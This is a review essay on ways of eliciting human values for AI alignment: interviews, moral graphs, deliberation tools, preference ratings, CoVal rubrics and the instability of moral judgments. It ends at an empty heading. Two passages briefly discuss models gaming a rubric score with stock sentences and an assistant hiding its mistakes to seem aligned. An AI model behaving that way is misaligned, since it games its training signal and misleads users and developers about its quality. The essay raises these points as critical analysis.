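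Next, participants judge which values are wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call a new value wiser than an old one if someone who learns to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one in that context, because the new one makes clear what mattered about the old one or balances it against something else. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another, and each participant reads three and says whether the person became wiser. On the parenting question, participants agreed that moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity made a person wiser, since both aim at a sense of achievement. They found no such gain between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment.

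If a majority agrees, the researchers draw an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one and label it with the context. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the top values, they used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by their links. It gives a value a high score if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. If people judge A wiser than B, and C wiser than A, then C also gets credit for being wiser than B, although nobody compared the two.

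Participants liked the process. About 89 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their value had a fair position in the graph. Three-quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. Participants also rated the method higher than other groups rated two exercises in which they voted on short statements using a program called Polis. These ratings are good evidence that people will accept the procedure, which matters if a company wants to claim public backing for its model's behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the cards are accurate, because people often enjoy talking about themselves even when the listener has misunderstood them.

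One published transcript suggests that this can happen. A Christian woman began by calling abortion murder, then told the chatbot, when questioned, that she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. The chatbot then produced the "Religious Adherence" card, which asks ChatGPT to help users follow their own religious beliefs. She objected that she couldn't encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow a false religion. After the chatbot pressed her twice more, she agreed that the card was right "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her and ended the interview. The card in the transcript doesn't include that restriction. A procedure for recording her values should include the condition she insisted on three times, even if developers have good reasons not to build it into a chatbot.

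The judgements of wisdom have a similar weakness. Klingefjord and colleagues told GPT-4 to write stories that make each change of value look like a plausible gain, so agreement partly measures how persuasive the stories are. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. One check would be to show half the participants an equally persuasive story in which somebody moves the other way. If most of them approved of giving up curiosity for discipline, the arrow from discipline to curiosity would be little evidence that curiosity is wiser.

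### Does experience rise to the top?

Klingefjord and colleagues claim, more boldly, that the process brings out expertise without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are. In ordinary voting, the many people who don't know a subject well can easily outvote the few who do. In a moral graph, people can recognise an experienced person's value as wiser than their own and give it their support.

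To test this, the researchers used a language model to identify 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in them, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22 per cent, or about 13 conversations. As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose to first place when ranked by PageRank but slipped slightly when ranked by direct votes.

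This is one value in one scenario, so it shows only that the claimed effect is possible. The 60 conversations contained 19 other values, and most of these participants expressed one of those instead. If experience moves a value up the graph, the other 19 should also tend to finish above values from people without such experience. "Informed Autonomy" might have risen because it appeals to everybody, or because GPT-4 wrote better stories about it. The Christian woman had come close to the decision herself, so she seems to meet the researchers' own criterion for relevant experience, yet a different value, "Faith-anchored personal growth", won in her part of the graph.

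A deeper problem is that people who have faced the same decision can still disagree about it. Some women who have considered an abortion want a chatbot to stress their freedom to choose, and others want it to stress their faith. A method that ranks one group's value highest favors some experienced people's values over others', so it needs an argument that the top value is wiser as well as more widely accepted.

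### Interviews with 80,508 people

Anthropic ran a far larger interview study in one week of December 2025. It invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to a version of Claude set up as an interviewer, and 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages accepted. The interviewer had a fixed list of questions but adapted its follow-ups to the replies. The main question about people's hopes was what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand.

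Claude also sorted the answers, assigning each person's main hope to one category but allowing several concerns per person. The most common hope, at 18.8 per cent, was "professional excellence", which meant leaving routine tasks to AI and focusing on harder work. Personal transformation followed at 13.7 per cent and life management, such as keeping track of schedules, at 13.5 per cent. These last two are so close that their order could easily depend on how Claude classified people who wanted both.

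Many people first said they wanted to be more productive, but gave a different aim when the interviewer followed up by asking what they hoped that would make possible. Someone who wanted AI to handle email turned out to want more time with family. A worker in Colombia first mentioned efficiency, then described a Tuesday when AI had left them time to cook with their mother. In the final classification, 11.1 per cent of people mainly wanted free time and 9.7 per cent mainly wanted financial independence.

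This is the clearest example so far of what an interview can add. A designer who had only the first answers might build an assistant that helps people answer twice as many emails, when they would rather answer the same number and go home earlier. Anthropic illustrates the change with quotations but doesn't say how many people made it. The question may also have encouraged the change, because asking what greater productivity would make possible implies that productivity must be a means to something else. A surgeon who simply loves operating may feel she has to come up with a better reason.

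Open questions also show what people think of without a list in front of them. In Anthropic's survey of Americans, 64 per cent marked job loss as a worry, whereas only 22.3 per cent of the interviewees brought up jobs or the economy. The most common concern in the interviews was unreliability, at 26.7 per cent. The two groups were very different, so this isn't a clean comparison of methods, but many people will tick a worry they wouldn't have raised themselves.

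Some of the answers conflicted. While 11.7 per cent complained that AI is too restricted, 10.8 per cent feared that it is too agreeable and goes along with people's delusions. Often the conflict was within one person. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Such a person wants support that doesn't leave her needing more of it. A survey that counted her once among the hopeful and once among the worried would miss this, and would be far less useful to a designer.

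The sample limits what anyone can conclude about humanity. Participants already found Claude worth using, and about 23,000 of them were in North America, compared with 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. Two-thirds viewed AI favourably overall, but Anthropic warns that such users may be unusually positive and that asking about hopes before concerns could also have made the answers more positive. It is also awkward that a company's product interviewed the company's own customers about AI and then classified their answers. Politeness may have softened some answers, and if Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of complaint, it could do so both when choosing follow-up questions and when sorting the replies.

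### Discussion in groups

Group discussion lets people hear each other's reasons, which an interview does not. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) brought 12 academic researchers together in four workshops of about three hours each to discuss how language models behave as research assistants. They started from the observation that values are often tacit, meaning that people act on them without being able to put them into words. So two weeks before the workshops, they gave participants a diary for recording moments when an AI's response didn't fit the situation.

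At the workshops, participants used these incidents to work out which of their values had been at risk, such as research integrity or sustainability. The diary seems sensible, since many people learn they care about something only when somebody ignores it. Some participants said the right response to a problem was not to use the AI at all, an option a form about how AI should behave would probably have left out. But twelve academics recruited through personal contacts can't represent users in general, and three-hour workshops are hard to run for thousands of people.

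*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that makes group discussion easier to scale. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate decisions come from free and reasoned discussion. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The members then criticise the winning statement in writing, and the system uses their criticisms to draft a new one.

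The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided after the process. Successful statements incorporated the minority's criticisms while still respecting the majority view. An online citizens' assembly representative of the British population reproduced the main results.

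A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, but a machine that only matched human mediators would still be useful because it can serve many groups at once. In the case of the medical assistant, it might lead both camps to an option missing from the yes-or-no form, asking first how much the patient wants to know.

The greater agreement is harder to interpret. People may have moved closer because they heard good reasons, or because they saw which way the group was going and didn't want to be left out. They also never spoke to each other directly, so a system that summarised one side's arguments badly could shift opinion without anyone noticing. A statement that everyone accepts may also hide a disagreement. "The assistant should respect the patient's wishes" would satisfy both sides, but wouldn't settle what to do when the patient hasn't expressed any.

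### Simulated respondents

A language model that can interview people might also learn to answer for them. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave a language model each transcript and told it to answer as that person would. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and answered them again two weeks later.

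The simulated people gave the same answers as the real ones about 69 per cent of the time, while the real people repeated their own answers about 81 per cent of the time. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the usual summary that the simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. By the same measure, simulations given only facts such as age, sex and race scored about 71 per cent, so the interviews added about 14 percentage points.

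Comparing the simulations with people's own consistency is fair, because no model could be expected to predict an answer that the person would change within a fortnight. But the 85 per cent is relative to that consistency, and about three in ten of the simulations' answers were wrong. People's changes of mind mostly cancel out in a large sample if they are random, but a larger sample doesn't help if a model makes the same mistake about everyone, for instance by making them all more moderate than they are.

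Simulations also seem to do worst on moral questions, where someone collecting values would most want to use them. Li and colleagues replaced their participants with GPT-4 playing invented characters, and found that it imitated people well on articles and email addresses but not on the ethics of stealing bread. Those characters contained much less detail than two-hour interviews. More recently, Xu and colleagues cited work from 2025 in which models given structured profiles of people's moral views still did little better than chance.

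In *Creating a Cooperative AI Policymaking Platform through Open-Source Collaboration* (2024), the non-profit Humanity Unleashed proposed an adaptive questionnaire about moral values and planned to try it first on Park and colleagues' simulated people. This is a reasonable way to find faults in a questionnaire, as long as real people answer it before anyone relies on the results.

Pew Research Center, one of the best-known American polling organisations, says that it does not "create or model synthetic public opinion". For its American polls, it questions a panel of roughly 10,000 randomly selected adults. It allows researchers to use AI to sort open-ended answers into categories, much as Anthropic did with its interviews, but people decide what to ask and supply the answers.

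For collecting values, Pew's rule seems right even if simulations become much more accurate. A simulated respondent is based on what a person said in an earlier interview. If a woman's father has died since her interview without knowing how ill he was, she may now want the medical assistant to speak up, and the only way to find out is to ask her.

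## Ratings of AI responses and the reasons behind them

People's judgements of a model's responses are much closer to usable training data than interview transcripts, which need several more steps before developers can train a model on them. Developers can use raters' comparisons of responses to train a reward model, or train the language model on the comparisons directly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reports that most developers depend heavily on this kind of human feedback but disclose little about how they use it.

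### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each response a score, r. If a share p of raters prefer response A to response B, then r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A.

Suppose a patient asks a medical assistant whether her cancer will come back. Response A asks how much she wants to know, B gives the survival figures, and C changes the subject. If 80 per cent of raters prefer A to B, the odds are 4 to 1 and their scores differ by ln 4, or 1.39. If 60 per cent prefer B to C, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the difference is 0.41. A therefore scores 1.79 points above C, and the formula predicts that 86 per cent of raters would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them. A reward model estimates scores from the text of the responses, so it can score responses that nobody has read.

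The prediction assumes that a single scale describes everyone's choices. But the 40 per cent who prefer C to B may want the assistant to avoid the subject. If they also prefer C to A, at most 60 per cent of raters prefer A to C, not the predicted 86 per cent.

### What a comparison leaves out

As with the kidney patients, the gap between two scores reflects how many raters agree, not how much they care. If every rater chooses A because they find it very slightly better written, the formula puts no limit on the gap. If 60 per cent choose A because they think B would do serious harm, the gap is only 0.41.

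A comparison also leaves out the rater's reasons and, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out, whether she was thinking of herself or of the public good. She can't ask for something that none of the responses offers.

*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much the missing reason can matter. A digital assistant handles a lecturer's email while she is away. She values consistency and has turned down requests for thesis extensions before. The assistant has her past decisions but not the values behind them, so it politely refuses a student who asks for an extension after a family emergency. The lecturer would have agreed, because in a case this serious she puts care for the student above consistency.

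Their remedy is a 13-item questionnaire on which users report whether a system seems to understand what matters to them and whether its actions reflect it. They developed it with 607 people and confirmed its two-part structure with another 259. The questionnaire would let the lecturer report the problem, but only after she had seen the email. An assistant that hid its mistakes well could also score highly, because the questionnaire measures how aligned a system seems to its user.

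### Ratings with a person attached

Developers can also collect more information along with each choice. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023.

Participants first described their own values and wrote a few sentences telling an AI how to behave. Most then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something people in their community disagree on. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number from participants so that one rating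 wouldn't influence the next.

Ratings of 90 and 30 show how strongly a person prefers one response to another, which a simple choice would not, and researchers can still turn them into a ranking. But as with other survey scales, people may use the numbers differently, so one person's 70 may be another's 50. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that using a slider takes more thought than making a choice, which adds noise.

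After each conversation, participants rated how much qualities such as factual accuracy had mattered to their choice of model. These ratings were only weakly related to what they had called important in the survey. Participants may not know what influences their choices, or the conversations may not have tested the qualities they care about, as when someone who values factual accuracy is choosing between four recipes.

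Americans rated even the most popular model highest only 45 per cent of the time when they saw it alongside three others picked at random. The ratings also depended partly on presentation. Longer responses scored higher, while refusals and responses with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" scored lower. These features explained only 6 per cent of the variation, but a reward model trained on the ratings would still learn these patterns, whether or not they reflect what participants value.

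The participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated. The researchers told the models to keep their responses to 50 words, which leaves little room to handle a difficult question well. The models are long out of date, but the data from participants is still useful. For example, *PRISM-X*, a 2026 set of experiments on personalised training, builds on it.

### One word, several demands

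Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale went back to the instructions that the 1,500 participants had written for an AI and sorted them by the values they mention, using a list based partly on Schwartz's theory. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49 per cent, followed by a category combining helpfulness, friendship and love, at 23 per cent.

But participants meant different things by truthfulness. Most simply asked for facts or accuracy. Among those who said more, some wanted the AI to present every side and let them decide, while others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts. A smaller group mentioned peer review or fact-checking. Some wanted the truth even when it is unpopular, and a few of them complained about political correctness.

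These demands lead to different behaviour, though people with any of them could honestly tick "truthfulness" on a form. Suppose a patient asks about a herbal cancer cure that doctors reject. Someone who wants expert consensus would want the assistant to say that it doesn't work. Someone who wants every side would also expect to hear the views of people who believe in it, and someone suspicious of official opinion might take the first answer as censorship. In one of the PRISM conversations, a participant dismissed factually correct replies about the safety of Covid vaccines as propaganda.

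Participants disagreed on some other matters. About 15 per cent mentioned whether an AI should seem human, and of these 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent didn't. About 11 per cent mentioned restrictions on what an AI will say, of whom 65 per cent were in favour and 23 per cent against. Many participants also attached conditions, for example that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". A rater can't express that condition by choosing between a warm response and a cold one.

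The percentages are rough. When a second person independently sorted a tenth of the instructions, agreement with the first was only 0.49 after correction for chance. The instructions averaged 40 words, so they record what came to mind first, and anyone who left out honesty may have taken it for granted.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked the facts in 50 of the conversations. Twelve responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the participant had chosen the response with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates how people who sincerely want the truth can train a model to be less accurate because they can't tell which responses are accurate.

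The paper also treats the false claims that leading models still make as a sign that current methods fail to identify what people want. That doesn't follow, because developers may know that people want accuracy and still not know how to achieve it.

### Responses that are too alike

Raters can only choose among the responses they see, and these usually come from language models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If a model produces four secular replies, the ratings won't reveal that difference, however many people take part.

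Researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose between a default response from Meta's Llama model and three that the researchers edited to express different values. Most of the prompts tested the two dimensions of the World Values Survey's cultural map, traditional against secular and survival against self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. But 21 language models, answering the same prompts in English, almost always leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a range that covered the preferences of only 41 per cent of participants.

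The main analysis excludes every case where a participant chose the default response, so the 41 per cent may understate how many people are content with what models already produce. The evidence that responses lack variety is stronger. When a model wrote four responses independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 per cent of the time, averaged across models. Making the models choose words more randomly didn't reliably increase the variety of values, because the responses expressed the same values in different words.

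Asking a single model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values" did help. The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival response rose from 30 to 53 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because one response of a given kind makes another of that kind less likely.

They then tested whether the extra variety improved training. They took the opening prompts from PRISM, had GPT-4o pick whichever response better fitted a given value, and trained models on its choices. Training on the original PRISM responses hardly improved the models' fit to that value, but models trained on the more varied responses beat their untrained versions about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4o both chose the responses and judged the results, so the experiment shows that variety makes a preference easier to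 learn but doesn't show whether the models satisfied actual people.

The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people compared the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much their opinions differ. For 44 per cent of comparisons, raters also explained their choice, which gives developers far more information than the choice alone. For example, one rater preferred response D because it recognised that children develop at their own pace.

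However, which values count as diverse still depends on the model. If it has never learned how a devout Hindu family in rural India would comfort a widow, asking it for variety won't produce that response.

### Asking for criteria as well as rankings

A written explanation is useful to a reader but hard to turn into a score. To collect reasons that could be added up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) had participants write and rate criteria for a good response to each prompt. A weighted list of such criteria is called a rubric.

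The data come from a study that also led OpenAI to change its Model Spec. According to the company's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could write in their own language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy.

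Participants ranked four responses to each prompt. A language model had written the responses to reflect different points of view, although according to OpenAI one of the four was an ordinary GPT-4o response. Participants ranked them once by their own preference and once by what would be best for the world, which ordinary comparisons don't separate. When a prompt asked whether people should stop eating beef, one participant preferred a response defending beef as part of many cultures' heritage, but thought a neutral one would be best for the world.

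Participants then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that the response should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant that it should avoid doing so, and a rating further from zero meant that the participant cared more. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which no other participant saw. After language models filtered out vague, contradictory and irrelevant entries, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

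Hitzig and colleagues released the results in two versions. The full version keeps all the remaining criteria, about 15 per prompt, even when they conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary and another is to include the Islamic context. For the core version, a language model, with human review, merged similar criteria and chose up to four highly rated ones that were compatible with each other.

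The core version is easier to use, but it can hide disagreement among participants. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. In the full version, participants on average favoured both stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral tone that doesn't scold. The core version includes neither. Its instructions are to warn him about the law, challenge the stereotype, mention the business benefits of women leaders, and not encourage advertisements aimed only at men. These are sensible, but they leave open whether the assistant should tell the man that he is doing wrong, which is probably what participants disagreed about most.

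### Turning criteria into a score

In the full version, each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A response's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest achievable total.

Suppose 16 people give one criterion an average rating of +6, and one person writes a second criterion and rates it −8. The first criterion counts for 6 times the fourth root of 16, or 12, and the second counts for −8. A response that meets both gets 4 out of a possible 12, or 0.33. A response that meets only the first gets the full 12.

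The fourth root is a compromise between ignoring the number of raters and counting every rater equally, and the choice makes a large difference.

| Multiply the average rating by | First criterion | Second criterion | Score for meeting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | −8 | −2/6 = −0.33 |
| Fourth root of the number of raters | 12 | −8 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| Number of raters | 96 | −8 | 88/96 = 0.92 |

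Under the rule CoVal uses, one person's objection cancels two-thirds of what 16 people wanted. This protects unusual views, which the ready-made criteria may have missed. But people who bother to write a criterion probably rate it strongly, and nobody else can moderate it, so the rule may give eccentric demands too much weight.

Scoring with the core version is simpler. A response that meets three of four criteria gets 0.75, so it is easy to see why one model scores higher than another. When a parent asked for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", GPT-5-Thinking met all four criteria and GPT-5-Chat met two. GPT-5-Chat did not encourage the parent to express unconditional love or offer a short script with ways to start the conversation. Someone who thinks the criterion about unconditional love is out of place can delete it, which changes the scores to 3 out of 3 and 2 out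 of 3.

The same example also shows how unreliable the scoring can be. One core criterion requires a neutral tone without personal opinions, and another requires the response to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Core criteria are supposed to be compatible, but these two are hard to reconcile. GPT-5-Chat received credit for both, although its reply leaves a blank for the family's own belief and never affirms that the relationships are equally legitimate.

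### Testing the score on new responses

A follow-up study used 140 of the prompts and had 982 participants, 685 from the original study and 297 new. For each prompt, Hitzig and colleagues took the response the crowd had liked best and had a language model rewrite it twice, once to meet more of the criteria and once simply to be clearer and more helpful. Participants ranked the original response and both rewrites.

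Both old and new participants preferred the response with the higher CoVal score in slightly over 60 per cent of individual comparisons, where guessing would give 50 per cent. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings into a single order for each prompt, the full version's scores matched that order for 75 per cent of pairs, and the core version's for 76 per cent.

The second result can be higher because averaging removes much of the disagreement between people. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer one response in every pair. A score that always matched the majority would still be right about only 70 per cent of individual choices. A score that matches the majority on 75 per cent of pairs is right about 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60 per cent of individual choices, close to what the study found. The score therefore predicts a group's preference much better than any one person's.

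On the four original responses, the scores matched the crowd's order less often, 61 per cent of the time for the full version and 58 per cent for the core. This is surprising, because the people who ranked those responses had also supplied the criteria, and because the original responses differed more widely in score. In the follow-up study, predictions were more accurate when scores differed more. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two sets of figures are hard to compare. The figures may be lower because the original responses took opposing views, whereas the new ones were three versions of a response that people already liked. If so, the lower figures are the better guide to how well CoVal predicts choices between conflicting values.

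### The score as a training target

A rubric gives each response a numerical score, which developers could use in training like a reward model's score. Hitzig and colleagues advise caution because people could easily mistake CoVal's score for an objective measure of quality. They present CoVal mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research, including controlled training experiments.

A model trained to maximise the score might learn to satisfy the criteria superficially, with long replies that address them one by one. This is especially likely with the full version, because a reply that met every criterion would often be far too long, and sometimes the criteria conflict, so no reply could meet them all. Training could also reinforce biased or harmful demands that some participants made. Where people are evenly split, a low score may reflect only their disagreement rather than a mistake by the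 model.

Criteria for the medical assistant would have the same weakness. Suppose participants agree that it should show sympathy, ask how much the patient wants to know and suggest that he talk to his family. A model trained on that rubric could earn full marks by adding three stock sentences to every reply, even when the patient has just said that he has no family left.

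## Why one person's answers are unreliable

Surveys, scenarios and ratings mostly rely on answers that each person gave only once. Suppose a woman says on Monday that a medical AI assistant should tell a patient about a poor prognosis without being asked, and on Thursday says of the same case that it shouldn't. Developers who asked her only on Monday wouldn't know that her answer had changed. If they asked her on both days, they would have to decide which answer to use, if either.

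A person who gives different answers on Monday and Thursday may have a settled view but have misread the question or clicked the wrong button on one of those days. The wording may have influenced her, if Monday's version mentioned the right to know and Thursday's mentioned frightened patients. Or she may have had no view until somebody asked, and formed one from whatever came to mind.

Collecting more data corrects only for slips. Asking her again with the same slanted wording will tend to produce the same slanted answer, and asking a thousand other people the same way gives a precise measure of how people respond to that slant. If she had no view, the average of her answers reflects what the questions brought to mind rather than something she already valued.

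*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that people can give answers without holding views to the political scientist Philip Converse. He found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions correlated only weakly over time. The psychologist Paul Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked, rather than recalling one they already have. A constructed preference can still be informative. If the woman favours disclosure in three-quarters of the settings in which researchers ask her, she leans that way, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training a model on such a leaning can be defensible.

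### The noise ceiling

Test-retest agreement is the share of questions that a person answers the same way on two occasions. Suppose a person has a stable view on every yes-or-no question but, at random, gives the opposite answer one time in ten. Her two answers to a question agree if both match her view (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both contradict it (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so her test-retest agreement is 82 per cent. A model that predicted her views perfectly would match 90 per cent of her answers on a single occasion. This is the noise ceiling, so a model that scores 88 per cent can improve by only about two percentage points.

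Slips are easy to correct. If she answers each question three times and researchers take the majority answer, the error rate falls from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. Slips also shrink majorities in a predictable way. If 55 per cent of people say yes and everyone slips one time in ten, the share who really favour disclosure is (0.55 − 0.1)/0.8, or about 56 per cent.

But 82 per cent agreement can arise in another way. Suppose she has a firm view on 64 questions out of 100 and mentally tosses a coin on the other 36. She repeats all 64 firm answers and, by chance, half of the rest, which again makes 82. In this case the best possible model matches only 82 per cent of her answers, and on the 36 coin-toss questions the majority of three answers is as random as a single answer. Two sittings can't distinguish these cases, but ten can, because slips would split her answers roughly nine to one on every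 question, while coin tosses would split them roughly evenly on 36 questions and leave the other 64 the same every time.

This difference affects how to interpret the accuracy of Park and colleagues' simulated Americans. The reported 85 per cent is relative to the 81 per cent of answers that the real people repeated. If all the changed answers were slips, the highest accuracy a simulation could reach would be about 90 per cent, and these simulations would have reached only 77 per cent of that.

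### The same kidney patients, again and again

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested how often people change their answers to the kind of question Freedman and colleagues used for their kidney-matching algorithm. The larger of its two studies recruited 82 people for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, nearly all between two patients who differed in features such as how many years of life a transplant would add. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

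Three of the six pairs were easy, and people gave their own usual answer to them at least 99 per cent of the time. The other three were controversial, and people gave their usual answer to them 86 to 88 per cent of the time. In one of these, patient A would gain 10 years, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. Some people never changed their answer to a controversial pair, while others chose each patient equally often. Only 5 of the 52 people in the analysis never changed an answer on any of the six pairs.

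The true rate of wavering may be higher. The analysis excludes the other 30 recruits, who answered fewer than half the questions, and people who stay for two weeks are probably more careful than people who leave. The measure also overstates the consistency of anyone who is guessing. Someone who tossed a coin at all 20 showings of a pair would still appear to have a "usual" answer, given about 59 per cent of the time.

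Careless clicking explains little of this inconsistency. A window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. People also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For the pair above, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual ones. People were least consistent when the choice between two patients was close for them, judging by how they weighed each feature in their other choices.

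*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version with up to five sessions. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and these people changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also trained a separate model on each person's choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

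Some of these changes may deserve respect. People who gave stable answers to the repeated pairs tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Their early choices are the better guide if they were getting tired, and their later ones if they were working out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle this, because they don't show why anyone changed.

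### What simple models miss

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) instead interviewed 20 members of the American public, asking them to explain their reasoning about two of the pairs on which people had earlier wavered. Half applied thresholds or similar adjustments. One said that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether it happens to one child or two, and so considered only whether a patient had any dependants. Some gave weight to waiting time only once it reached about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average. Others counted children only if they were young.

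Many models of moral choice multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results, so they can't represent some rules that people follow. Suppose a model counts each child as four years of life. Patient A has one child and would gain 12 years, for a score of 16. Patient B has two children and would gain 10 years, for a score of 18, so the model predicts B. But a person who considers only whether each patient has any children, and then how many years each would gain, picks A every time, because both have children. A researcher who sees only the mismatch may call it noise, although the person is consistent.

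In the interviews, four people also changed their opinion of a feature while discussing it, including one who had said that ability to work shouldn't matter and then used it as a sign of quality of life. Six lacked confidence in their judgements, and some wanted more information. Keswani and colleagues point out that people may fill in missing information differently at different times. Someone who reads only that a patient is obese may imagine a genetic condition one day and a bad diet the next, and answer differently even though her values haven't changed.

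### Framing and order

The best-known evidence that a question's wording can distort the answer comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, in which Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. According to a summary quoted on Bookmate, an e-book service, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When a second group read the same programmes described by how many people would die, most took the gamble.

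Someone designing a medical assistant could therefore get opposite advice about risky operations by asking about survivors or about deaths.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which moral dilemmas were presented affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. In one dilemma, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man in front of it. Participants were more likely to judge the two acts alike if they read about the pushing first. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so asking people for principles instead of verdicts doesn't avoid the problem.

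In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of them to consider other versions and wordings of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This didn't reduce order or framing effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they were experts on these issues or already had a stable opinion. A guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, reports that later studies confirmed the order effects. Philosophers use these dilemmas because they are hard, though, so the results don't suggest that question order affects anyone's view of clear cases such as gratuitous cruelty.

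### Defending answers they did not give

The men who explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected were judging strangers' looks. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested whether this effect, called choice blindness, also occurs with moral opinions. The experimenters asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One was that governments ought to be forbidden from monitoring email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When people turned the page, the slip of paper holding the statements came off and revealed a version in which two of them had the opposite meaning. The experimenters then asked people to read out those statements with their ratings and explain their ratings.

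People noticed only 47 per cent of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of people missed at least one, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked. People who described their moral convictions as strong were no more likely to notice. Those who had given more extreme ratings noticed more often, but people still missed 31 per cent of the reversals at the very ends of the scale.

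Someone who doesn't notice that her answer has been reversed may still have had a view. She has good reason to trust her own form, and may defend what it says without checking her memory. But if she can argue fluently for either side, her argument is poor evidence of why she gave her original answer.

### The same effects in ratings of AI responses

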